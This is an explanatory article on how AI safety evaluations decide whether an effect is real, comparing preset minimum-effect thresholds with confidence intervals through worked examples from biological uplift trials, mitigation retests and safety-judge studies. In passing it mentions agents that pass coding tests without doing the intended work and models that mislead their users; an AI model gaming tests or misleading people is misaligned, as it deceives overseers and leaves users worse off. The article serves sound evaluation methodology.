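# Deciding whether an effect is real in AI safety evaluations: minimum effect thresholds and confidence intervals

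## What a safety evaluation measures and what the decision rule must settle

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do serious harm or help people do it, or whether a safeguard against such harm works. Developers and government institutes run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and use the results to help decide whether to release a model, restrict access to it or add protections. A single score is rarely enough to make such a decision. Suppose a fifth of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a chatbot's help. That result is alarming if almost nobody completes the task without the chatbot, but much less so if a fifth of novices can do it with a search engine. Many evaluations therefore compare outcomes under two conditions that differ in one respect.

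Results nearly always differ somewhat, even between equivalent conditions, because people vary in skill, tasks vary in difficulty, and a language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions. Evaluators therefore need a decision rule that specifies in advance which results will count as a real effect. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that evaluation results inform decisions that require a clear-cut choice, and that mistakes in either direction do harm. Overlooking a dangerous capability can lead to a reckless release, while an overly strict evaluation holds back useful models and may leave people distrusting evaluators by the time a real risk emerges. Two simple rules, one based on a minimum effect threshold and the other on a confidence interval, can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data when samples are small.

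### Three comparisons

In an uplift trial, researchers divide people, ideally at random, into a group with access to a model and a group without it, and give both groups the same task. The group without the model can normally still use the internet, because the trial is meant to measure what the model adds to what anyone can already use. Anthropic's 2025 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes one such trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders from Deloitte scored the plans, and the average was 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed.

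Being able to produce a written plan does not show that someone can carry it out in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The group with access did slightly worse, which shows why the word "uplift" can mislead. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative. A model that misleads its users can leave them worse off than a search engine would.

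Other evaluations compare a model before and after a mitigation, a change intended to make it less dangerous, such as extra training to refuse certain requests or a filter on its output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, describes the company's use of two kinds of test. Tests of dangerous capabilities establish whether mitigations are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse the protected model, establishes whether they suffice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, reports uplift trials of an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning. Uplift exceeded the researchers' limits only in the radiological domain. The developers then added training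 data aimed at the problem and updated the content filter, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the limits.

When an evaluation compares a model before and after a mitigation, the hoped-for effect is a fall in measured risk, so a false alarm here means mistaking a chance dip for a working safeguard. An evaluator who makes this mistake will release a model as dangerous as the old one. Measured risk also tends to fall on a retest even if the mitigation is useless, because a high first reading prompted the retest, and high readings are partly due to chance.

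The third comparison needs no human participants. Evaluators send a model the same requests with and without a cue in the prompt, such as a safety instruction or a hint that the conversation is a test, and compare how often it behaves badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports roughly this kind of comparison. On Anthropic's website, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, which includes safety instructions. Developers who access the model directly can leave it out. The model handled harmful requests better with the system prompt than without it. Because the prompt contains many instructions, the result cannot show which of them made the difference.

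### Why the samples are small

Studies with human participants are expensive and can end up with small groups. Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and paid participants by the hour. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000 and ended with 527 usable participants. These were divided among three experimental groups in each of four weapon domains, which left between 35 and 49 people per group.

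Grading adds to the cost of a study. In the Amazon study, each plan's score was based on four to six expert ratings, and Gupta and colleagues cite the cost of those experts as a limit on repeating the exercise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, acknowledges that a well-powered uplift study requires a large sample but that evaluators may have to settle for a small one. It notes that some organisations may use their own employees or recruit only people with a security clearance.

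Uplift trials are also slow. According to the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ethical review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months. Developers release new models in the meantime, and both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while Hong and colleagues were running their laboratory experiments with novices. Some trials therefore stay very small. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants, which showed no sign of uplift but which Anthropic says gave no strong evidence either way. Other trials are never run, and Anthropic now reserves the right to skip uplift trials, which it classes as "high-effort", for models that do not advance the frontier.

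Tests without human participants are limited instead by a shortage of good tasks. The Claude 4 system card reports a set of 33 expert-written questions about biological weapons, a DNA-screening test built on 10 pathogens and a suite of six computational biology evaluations. Running a model through such a set again is easy, but it reduces only part of the noise in the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this noise into variation from which questions the evaluators happened to write and variation from the model's inconsistency in answering them. Repeated runs reduce only the second. In his worked example, where answers are marked right or wrong and difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, repeated runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error defined below). To reduce the rest, evaluators have to write more questions.

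### Effect, estimate and error

The effect is the true difference between two conditions, as it would appear with unlimited data. A study can only estimate the effect, and its estimate is the difference in the data it collected. The standard error (SE) is how far the estimate typically falls from the effect by chance.

For success rates the standard error is easy to compute. Miller gives one formula for the standard error of a single success rate and another for the difference between two separately measured scores. Put together, for two groups of n trials each, they become

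SE = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ]

where p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. (In other comparisons, p₀ and p₁ are the rates in the two conditions.) Each term is largest when the success rate is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the rate nears 0% or 100%. Since n sits under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many participants, which is why small studies are so hard to rescue by adding a few people.

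The formula assumes that the two groups are separate and that the trials are independent. If the same questions appear in both conditions, as they do when evaluators test a prompt cue, the two sets of scores tend to be correlated. In that case, Miller recommends calculating the difference in scores for each question, which usually gives a smaller standard error without requiring more trials.

A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true effect in a stated share of repeated studies, 95% unless stated otherwise. The simplest version runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. People often misread the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true effect. Some studies report a ratio instead of a difference, in which case "no effect" corresponds to 1 rather than zero. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice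 Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, all of it well above 1.

Any rule for calling effects real can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is calling an effect real when the true effect is zero. A miss is failing to call an effect real when the true effect is at least the preset minimum, δ (delta). This minimum is the smallest effect that matters for the decision, and it is fixed before anyone sees the data. The definition of a miss needs it because overlooking a smaller effect doesn't count as a mistake.

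Power is the probability that a decision rule will detect a true effect of a stated size. The size matters because the same study can have high power to detect a huge effect and very little to detect a modest one. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. The tasks proved far harder than they had assumed. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, they estimated their power at about 36% for a model that doubled the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). Such a study would miss an effect of that size nearly two times in three, so its null result on the core sequence is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

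### Ten of 50 against 18 of 50

Suppose that researchers assign 100 novices at random to two groups of 50 and give one group access to a model. Without the model 10 of 50 succeed at the task, or 20%. With it 18 of 50 succeed, or 36%. The calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 36% − 20% | 16 percentage points |
| Standard error | √(0.20 × 0.80/50 + 0.36 × 0.64/50) | about 8.8 points |
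| 95% interval | 16 ± 1.96 × 8.8 | about −1 to +33 points |

Let the minimum effect threshold, δ, be 10 points. In a real evaluation, this figure would have to come from the decision at stake. Under the threshold rule, an effect counts as real if the estimate is at least δ, and under the interval rule, it counts as real if its confidence interval excludes zero.

The effect counts as real under the threshold rule, because the estimate of 16 points is well above the minimum of 10, but not under the interval rule, because the interval extends just below zero. The simple interval is only approximate with 50 people per group, and better methods shift its ends a little.

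Both verdicts are arithmetically correct. The threshold rule tests whether the measured difference is large enough to matter, and 16 points is. The rule doesn't depend on sample size, so 36% against 20% would also pass with 25 people in each group. The interval rule tests whether chance alone could have produced the difference, and here it could have. If the model were useless and everyone had a 28% chance of success (the combined rate for the two groups), a gap of eight or more successes in either direction would still occur in roughly one study in ten.

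An effect can also be hard to attribute to chance but too small to meet the minimum. In a hypothetical automated test with 10,000 requests in each condition, a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests without a cue and 22% with it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 3 percentage points. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but the whole interval is far below a minimum of 10 points.

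Both questions have come up in published uplift studies. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* (2024) found that access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 on a 10-point scale and students' by 0.25. Neither rise was statistically significant, so chance remained a reasonable explanation, and OpenAI called for more research on how large a rise should cause concern. Gupta and colleagues answered both questions beforehand by requiring statistical significance at the 5% level and a rise of at least 10% of the scale.

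In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the cell-culture task gave the results closest to the invented figures. Novices had to keep a line of human cells alive through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes, and 68.8% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference of about 13.5 points. Applied to these rates and group sizes, the formula above gives an interval from about −2 to +29 points, so with a 10-point minimum the two rules would have given different answers here as well.

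## Requiring the estimate to reach a preset minimum

To apply the threshold rule, evaluators choose a scale for the difference between the two conditions and set a minimum δ on that scale before running the evaluation. They call the effect real if the estimate is at least δ. In the invented trial of 100 novices, where success rose from 20% to 36%, the estimate of 16 percentage points passed a minimum of 10. Nearly all the judgement is in choosing the scale and the minimum, and changing either can reverse the verdict on the same data.

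### Choosing a scale

Suppose a model raises the share of people who complete a dangerous task from 1% to 2%. This one-point rise falls far short of a 10-point minimum but meets a minimum of twice the baseline rate. In the invented trial, the 16-point rise from 20% to 36% meets the 10-point minimum but falls short of the other, because 36% is only 1.8 times the baseline rate.

| Rise in success rate | Difference | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
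|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| 20% to 36% | 16 points | 1.8 | 2.25 |

Even which of the two effects is larger depends on the scale. The first is larger as a ratio of rates, but the second is larger on the other two measures. This problem is well known in medical research, where Norton, Miller and colleagues showed that ranking treatments by these three measures can produce very different orders.

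Harm usually depends on the difference in success rates. If 1,000 people attempt the task, the first rise adds 10 successes and the second adds 160. Relative figures can also make a small change sound large. In an example from *Taking equity into consideration when assessing the findings of a systematic review*, lowering a risk from 2.4% to 2% is a 17% reduction, or 4 fewer cases per 1,000 people. A developer describing a new filter could truthfully report a similar result either way. Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed without the model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only five did so on the core laboratory sequence, so one more success in that group would have raised the baseline by a fifth, and with no successes the ratio would have been undefined.

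Ratios can still be useful because a test is seldom exactly as hard as the real task. If 1% of people complete the real task, evaluators can't assume that a 16-point rise on an easy test means a 16-point rise on the real one. A ratio of 1.8 might carry over, but evaluators would need a reason to think so.

For graded work, evaluators can state the minimum in marks, as Gupta and colleagues did with 10% of the scoring scale, or in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, prefer raw units such as marks. Dividing a difference by the standard deviation makes the same rise look smaller in a more varied group of participants, and the result is harder to connect to any consequence.

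### Deriving the minimum from harm or from a decision

Evaluators can derive δ from a model of harm that links test scores to real-world outcomes. They estimate how many people would attempt the act, how much a higher test score raises their chance of success, and how many additional successes would be intolerable. If 200 people a year would try, and each point on the test adds one percentage point to their real chance of success, a limit of two extra successes a year gives a δ of 1 point. A minimum set this way is the best justified as the point where real danger starts, but its accuracy depends on the guesses used to calculate it, and nobody knows the number of attempts very well.

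Developers often state the threshold in words, not numbers. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* discusses the threshold behind Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, which concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators can't compare an estimate with this threshold until someone defines "significantly" as a quantity.

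Evaluators can also set δ to the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks harmful requests but also turns away some legitimate ones. Above a certain rate of harmful answers, the filter prevents enough harm to justify turning away those legitimate requests, and that rate supplies the minimum. Riesthuis and Cribbie describe this as cost-benefit analysis. They also describe asking a panel of experts to agree on a figure, and finding the smallest change that people notice in themselves. The last method suits a pain treatment better than a weapons evaluation.

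A minimum chosen for one decision applies only to that decision. A developer might reasonably start extra monitoring after a 2-point rise, because monitoring takes few resources, but require a 15-point rise before cancelling a release. An estimate of 8 points would then justify the monitoring but not the cancellation.

Many published minimums have neither kind of support. Riesthuis and Cribbie examined 60 of them in 42 psychology articles and found no justification for 17. For another 15, the researchers had based the minimum on effect sizes from earlier studies, which show what is common in a field but not how large an effect must be to matter.

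### Rerun noise as a minimum

Evaluators can rerun a language model under the same conditions and measure how much the result varies, which is rarely possible with human participants. Some then use that variation to set their minimum. For *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, researchers ran every model three times in every condition before comparing any of them. The standard deviation between runs was 0.70 points. They multiplied this by 1.96, and by √2 because both runs in a comparison vary, to get a minimum gap of 1.93 points between two single runs. They describe any smaller gap as flat.

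This rule has the form of a threshold but works much like a confidence interval. The 1.93-point floor marks where rerun noise stops being a good explanation for a gap, and it doesn't show whether a gap of 2 points is large enough to matter. The floor is also an estimate with its own error. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.37% of 4,116 results changed between two runs, and acknowledges that one pair of runs gives only one estimate of the noise.

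Reruns under identical conditions also miss the variation caused by differences in setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same Claude model's score on a set of programming tasks differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

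The rerun floor also omits the noise from the choice of questions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data variance. A gap can exceed the floor and still depend on which questions were in the test. The floor works best as a check on a minimum that evaluators have derived by other means. If that minimum, δ, is smaller than the rerun noise, they need more runs or a bigger test.

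Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, accounted for rerun noise separately from the preset minimum. They studied safety judges, language models that read a record of another AI system's actions together with a written policy and label the actions safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy, had three human annotators confirm that its meaning was unchanged, and measured how often verdicts flipped. They also gave each judge the identical prompt three times and measured how often its verdicts disagreed, a rate they call jitter. They subtracted jitter from the flip rate after rewording to get the excess flip rate, and they had registered in advance that only an excess above 5% would matter in practice.

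| Judge | Excess flip rate | Jitter | Excess above 5%? | Interval above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 6.8% | No | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0.7% | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 5.0% | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 1.1% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | 6.3% | No | No |

The two rates add up to about 8% of verdicts flipping for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without the reruns, the two judges would look about equally sensitive to wording, even though most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were jitter.

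DeepSeek's excess is statistically significant even though it is smaller than its jitter, because the jitter rate measures how often a single verdict changes, while the excess is an average over hundreds of verdicts, in which random changes largely cancel. An evaluator who used the 5% jitter rate as δ would be confusing the two. Evaluators also have to decide what to average over when they set δ. When the rewording moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the front, the excess was 6.4% for Claude Haiku and 9.1% for DeepSeek, so both would have passed the 5% minimum on that rewording alone.

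*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured the same kind of instability in refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small models 20 times, varying the random seed, which starts the model's random choices of words, and the temperature, which controls how random those choices are. Judge models labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, one sample per request agreed with the majority of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time. When the comparison was with the majority of five seeds at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the instability came from the judging. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at temperature 0, but for nine of those requests the judge didn't give all five responses the same label.

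The overall refusal rate can vary between reruns by much less than the 7.5% disagreement rate on single requests. If labels on different requests vary independently, that much disagreement gives the refusal rate over 876 requests a rerun standard error of less than 1 point. On a set of 33 questions, the size of the biological weapons set in the Claude 4 system card, the same disagreement rate could produce a standard error of almost 5 points. A minimum based on rerun noise therefore falls as the test grows, unlike one based on harm or on a decision.

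### The minimum detectable effect is a different quantity

Researchers planning a study often calculate its minimum detectable effect, the true effect that the design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. The name makes it easy to confuse with δ, but the minimum detectable effect is calculated from the standard error, whereas researchers choose δ by deciding how large an effect must be to matter.

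MDRC, an organisation that evaluates social programmes, explains the calculation in *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to exceed that threshold, the true effect has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or roughly 2.8 standard errors (MDRC gives 2.83). This is the minimum detectable effect, so estimates between 1.96 and 2.8 standard errors are significant even though they are below it. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is significant if it is at least 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect.

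In the invented trial, the standard error is 8.8 points, so an estimate becomes significant at about 17 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 25. An evaluator who used 25 as δ would declare a 20-point rise unimportant only because the trial had just 50 people per group. The opposite mistake is to assume that a trial with a δ of 10 points can reliably detect a 10-point effect. Lowering the minimum detectable effect to 10 would take nearly 300 people per group.

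*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models on four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two responses. Each judge evaluated every item under two wordings of the instruction, and also evaluated it twice under the same wording. The effect is how much less often a judge agrees with itself when the instruction is reworded than when it is repeated. The researchers treated an effect below 0.02, or 2 points of agreement, as too small to matter.

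They also calculated a minimum detectable effect for each combination of judge and task, which they call a cell, and counted the cells whose estimate was smaller than that minimum. There were 10 of 24 such cells on factuality, 13 of 24 on relevance and 13 of 20 on preference. So in about half the cells on these three tasks, they could not reliably detect an effect of the size they reported. No coherence cell had this problem, because the losses there were much larger.

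Low power limits what an evaluator can conclude when an estimate fails the threshold rule. Nine relevance cells had estimates within 0.02 of zero, but a small estimate from a low-powered test is poor evidence of a small effect, so Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to report relevance as a null result. But they go too far in calling every estimate below its own minimum detectable effect uninformative. The judge GLM-5.2 lost 0.030 on factuality, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.056. The width of that interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.037, which is larger than the estimate. Yet the estimate exceeds the 0.02 minimum and its interval excludes zero, which is the case MDRC describes.

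### How often the rule calls an effect real

Estimates from repeated studies scatter around the true effect, θ (theta), in an approximately normal bell curve whose width is the standard error. The probability that the threshold rule calls the effect real is the share of that curve at or above δ:

P(call) = 1 − Φ((δ − θ)/SE)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. With a δ of 10 points and a standard error held at 8.8, the formula gives:

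| True effect θ | Probability of a call |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 13% |
| 5 points | 29% |
| 10 points | 50% |
| 16 points | 75% |
| 20 points | 87% |

When the true effect is exactly δ, the fraction inside the formula is zero, so the probability is one half whatever the standard error. A study of 50,000 people would miss the effect as often as a study of 50, because the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the cut-off. To detect an effect of δ more than half the time, evaluators have to set the cut-off below δ. In the invented trial, detecting a true 10-point effect 80% of the time would require a cut-off of about 2.6 points, which a model with no effect would pass nearly 40% of the time.

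The false-alarm rate is the value of the formula at θ = 0, which is 1 − Φ(δ/SE). The rule does not fix this rate, which varies with the minimum and the sample size. In this trial, it is 29% with a 5-point minimum, 13% with a 10-point minimum and about 1% with a 20-point minimum. An evaluator who derives δ from harm accepts whatever false-alarm rate results, and may never calculate it.

### A minimum chosen after the results

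The formula assumes that δ is fixed before the data arrive. If an evaluator instead looks at the estimate first and, whenever it is positive, picks a minimum just below it, the false-alarm rate is about 50% whatever the stated minimum, because the estimate will be positive about half the time even when the model has no effect. Few people would do this deliberately, but there are usually reasonable arguments for a range of minimums, and knowing the estimate makes some of them more attractive.

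Riesthuis and Cribbie worry that researchers will favor a smaller minimum so they can report an effect that matters. A developer testing a mitigation has the same incentive, but one testing for a dangerous capability has an incentive to set a larger minimum, which lets the model pass. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes explicit warning triggers for biological risk partly because they would leave less room for motivated reasoning once results are in. In the psychology review, researchers had set the minimum after the study in 6 of 60 cases, and the timing was unclear in about 10 others.

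Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they declared their 0.02 minimum after the results for the first of the 25 judges were in. Averaged over judges, rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 on coherence, 0.057 on factuality, 0.045 on preference and 0.034 on relevance. All four averages exceed 0.02, but relevance would have failed with a minimum of 0.04, and preference would also have failed with 0.05. Nothing suggests that the researchers picked the figure to get a result, and most of the data came later. Still, the verdict for coherence is much more reliable than the one for relevance, because it would hold under any plausible minimum.

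### The case for the rule

A preset minimum is easy to apply, and once a developer publishes δ and the two success rates, anyone can check the verdict by subtracting one rate from the other and comparing the difference with δ. If δ was chosen based on harm or on a decision the result will inform, the verdict also bears directly on what to do next, unlike a finding of statistical significance.

The advantage is greatest in large samples, where tiny differences become statistically significant. A 10-point minimum screens out the 2-point rise in the hypothetical test with 10,000 requests per condition. In real data, the 5% minimum set by Weng and colleagues separated the significant but modest averages for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek from the larger one for Gemini.

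*JudgeSense* gives a mathematical reason for setting a minimum. On its measure, the expected effect is a loss whenever two wordings of a prompt lead a judge to answer with even slightly different probabilities. Two wordings will almost never produce identical probabilities, so the researchers consider an effect of exactly zero ruled out before collecting any data. With enough items, nearly every judge would show a statistically significant loss, and evaluators would still need a minimum to tell which judges they can use.

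## Requiring the confidence interval to exclude zero

Under the interval rule, an effect counts as real if its confidence interval excludes zero, so evaluators don't have to decide how large an effect must be to matter. They instead choose a confidence level, almost always 95%, which sets the false-alarm rate if the interval is valid. The usual interval is often too narrow when samples are small or results depend on one another, and the rule then gives more false alarms than the confidence level implies.

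### The interval as a significance test

The simple 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is also the cut-off for a significance test at the 5% level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the test and the interval therefore share the same assumptions and are equally unreliable when those fail.

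In the invented trial, where success rose from 20% to 36%, the estimated effect of 16 percentage points is 1.81 standard errors from zero, so the confidence interval includes zero. The p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the model had no effect, is about 0.07.

When there is no effect, 2.5% of estimates fall more than 1.96 standard errors above zero and another 2.5% fall at least that far below it. Only the high estimates would lead an evaluator to report that a harmless model helps people do harm, so the rate of such false alarms is 2.5%. Unlike the threshold rule's false-alarm rate, this rate is the same with 50 people per group as with 5,000.

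### One-sided and two-sided versions

The ordinary 95% interval is two-sided because it allows for an effect in either direction. An evaluator who would act only on an increase in danger can use a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% chance of a false positive on the harmful side. The evaluator then calls the effect real if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.96.

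The same result can pass the one-sided test and fail the two-sided one, as the invented trial does. Its two-sided interval extends to about −1 point, but its one-sided lower limit is 16 − 1.645 × 8.8, or about +1.5 points. The outcomes differ because an evaluator who uses the one-sided test accepts a 5% false-alarm rate in the harmful direction instead of 2.5%. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level would give the same outcome as the two-sided interval.

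A one-sided test is reasonable when evaluators fix the direction in advance and would treat a change in the other direction the same as no change. If they pick the direction after seeing the estimate, a one-sided test at the 5% level will declare an effect in 10% of studies where none exists. A developer testing a mitigation needs the opposite direction from one testing a dangerous capability. Reports should give the direction and the level along with the verdict, because "significant at 5%" could refer to either the one-sided or the two-sided cut-off.

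### How often the rule calls an effect real

For a true effect θ in the harmful direction, the probability that the whole 95% interval lies above zero is

P(call) = Φ(θ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal curve below z. For a one-sided test at 5%, 1.645 replaces 1.96. With the standard error held at 8.8 points, as in the invented trial, the probabilities are:

| True effect θ | 95% interval above zero | One-sided test at 5% |
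|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 5% |
| 5 points | 8% | 14% |
| 10 points | 20% | 31% |
| 16 points | 44% | 57% |
| 20 points | 62% | 73% |
| 25 points | 81% | 88% |

With 50 people per group, the interval rule would miss a true effect of exactly δ (10 points) in about four out of five trials. Even if the true effect were 16 points, the size observed in the invented trial, the interval would include zero more than half the time.

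An interval that includes zero is therefore poor evidence that an effect is absent. In the invented trial, the data are as compatible with a 32-point rise as with no effect, and they fit a 16-point rise better than either. For the core sequence in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the simple interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, and a 6-point rise would nearly double the internet group's success rate. To show that an effect is absent or negligible, evaluators need a test designed for that purpose.

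### Small samples make the simple interval too narrow

The 2.5% false-alarm rate holds only if a 95% interval covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few results.

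A confidence interval calculated from the standard error fails most visibly when every attempt has the same outcome. Suppose a filter blocks all 50 attacks in a test. The observed failure rate is 0%, the standard error is √(0 × 1/50) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval rules out any failure rate above 0%, even though a filter that lets through 3% of attacks would block 50 in a row more than a fifth of the time.

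To measure the problem more generally, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which a model answers 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, and generated 200 datasets of each size for each accuracy. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. The coverage at smaller sizes follows by direct calculation from the same assumptions:

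| Questions | Coverage of the simple 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 50% |
| 10 | about 77% |
| 30 | about 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

Zero-width intervals explain much of the shortfall. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is every possible score. With three questions, two of the four possible scores (0 of 3 and 3 of 3) produce a zero-width interval. The coverage figures are averages, and coverage is better for accuracies near 50% and worse near 0% or 100%. Safety evaluations often produce results near those extremes, because developers hope that dangerous behaviour is rare.

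Coverage is also far below 95% when evaluators compare two small groups, which can cause false alarms. Suppose 3 of 10 people succeed with a model and none of 10 succeed without it. Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon had groups of similar size. The simple interval runs from +2 to +58 points, so the effect counts as real under the rule. But the group without the model adds nothing to the standard error, as if its success rate were known to be exactly zero. If the same three people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put all three in the model group about one time in ten.

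### Intervals that work in small samples

For a single success rate, the usual replacement is the Wilson interval. The simple interval uses the standard error at the observed rate, which is zero when the observed rate is zero. Wilson's method goes through every possible true rate p and keeps those for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself would produce. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

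[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 failures in n attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), so the filter that blocked all 50 attacks could have a true failure rate of up to about 7%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which studies agents that pass coding tests without doing the intended work, reports Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are close to zero.

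Newcombe's method combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference. If D is the observed difference, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits for each group, the new limits are

lower = D − √[ (p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p̂₀)² ]

upper = D + √[ (u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₀ − l₀)² ]

In the invented trial, the Wilson intervals are 11.2% to 33.0% without the model and 24.1% to 49.9% with it. The lower limit for the difference is 16 − √(11.9² + 13.0²), or −1.6 percentage points.

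Evaluators can compute the Agresti–Caffo interval on a pocket calculator. They add one success and one failure to each group and then compute the simple interval. In the invented trial, the counts become 11 of 52 and 19 of 52, which gives a difference of 15.4 points, a standard error of 8.8 points and an interval from about −2 to +33 points.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is how plausible each success rate was before the trial. Bowyer and colleagues treat all rates as equally plausible. After a group has S successes and F failures, the plausibility of each rate follows a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, which peaks at the observed rate. To get the interval, a computer draws thousands of pairs of rates, one from each group's distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The draws also give the probability that the model helps at all, which is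 about 96% in the invented trial. A confidence interval doesn't give this probability, which depends on the prior.

| Method | 10 of 50 against 18 of 50 | 0 of 10 against 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | −1 to +33 points | +2 to +58 points |
| Newcombe | −2 to +32 | −4 to +60 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −2 to +33 | −6 to +56 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | −2 to +32 | −4 to +55 |

The choice of method hardly matters with 50 people per group, but with 10 per group and a count of zero in one group, all three alternatives lead to the opposite conclusion.

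Exact methods use the binomial distribution instead of an approximation. The Clopper–Pearson interval does this for one rate, and Fisher's exact test does it for a comparison of two. Both keep the error rate at or below the stated level whatever the sample size, but they are stricter than that level requires, so they miss more real effects. On the invented trial, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.12, or 0.059 in its one-sided version. The trial's narrow pass on the one-sided test therefore depended on the bell-curve approximation.

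Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian intervals for comparisons. Their main simulation favors the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions and with fixed accuracies, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide but generally contained the true value at least as often as the simple intervals did.

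*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested seven kinds of interval on samples of 10 to 250 and found the simple interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate. A bootstrap redraws the observed data many times, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. The Wilson interval is also imperfect, since for 11 trials with a true rate of 95%, it covers that rate just under 90% of the time.

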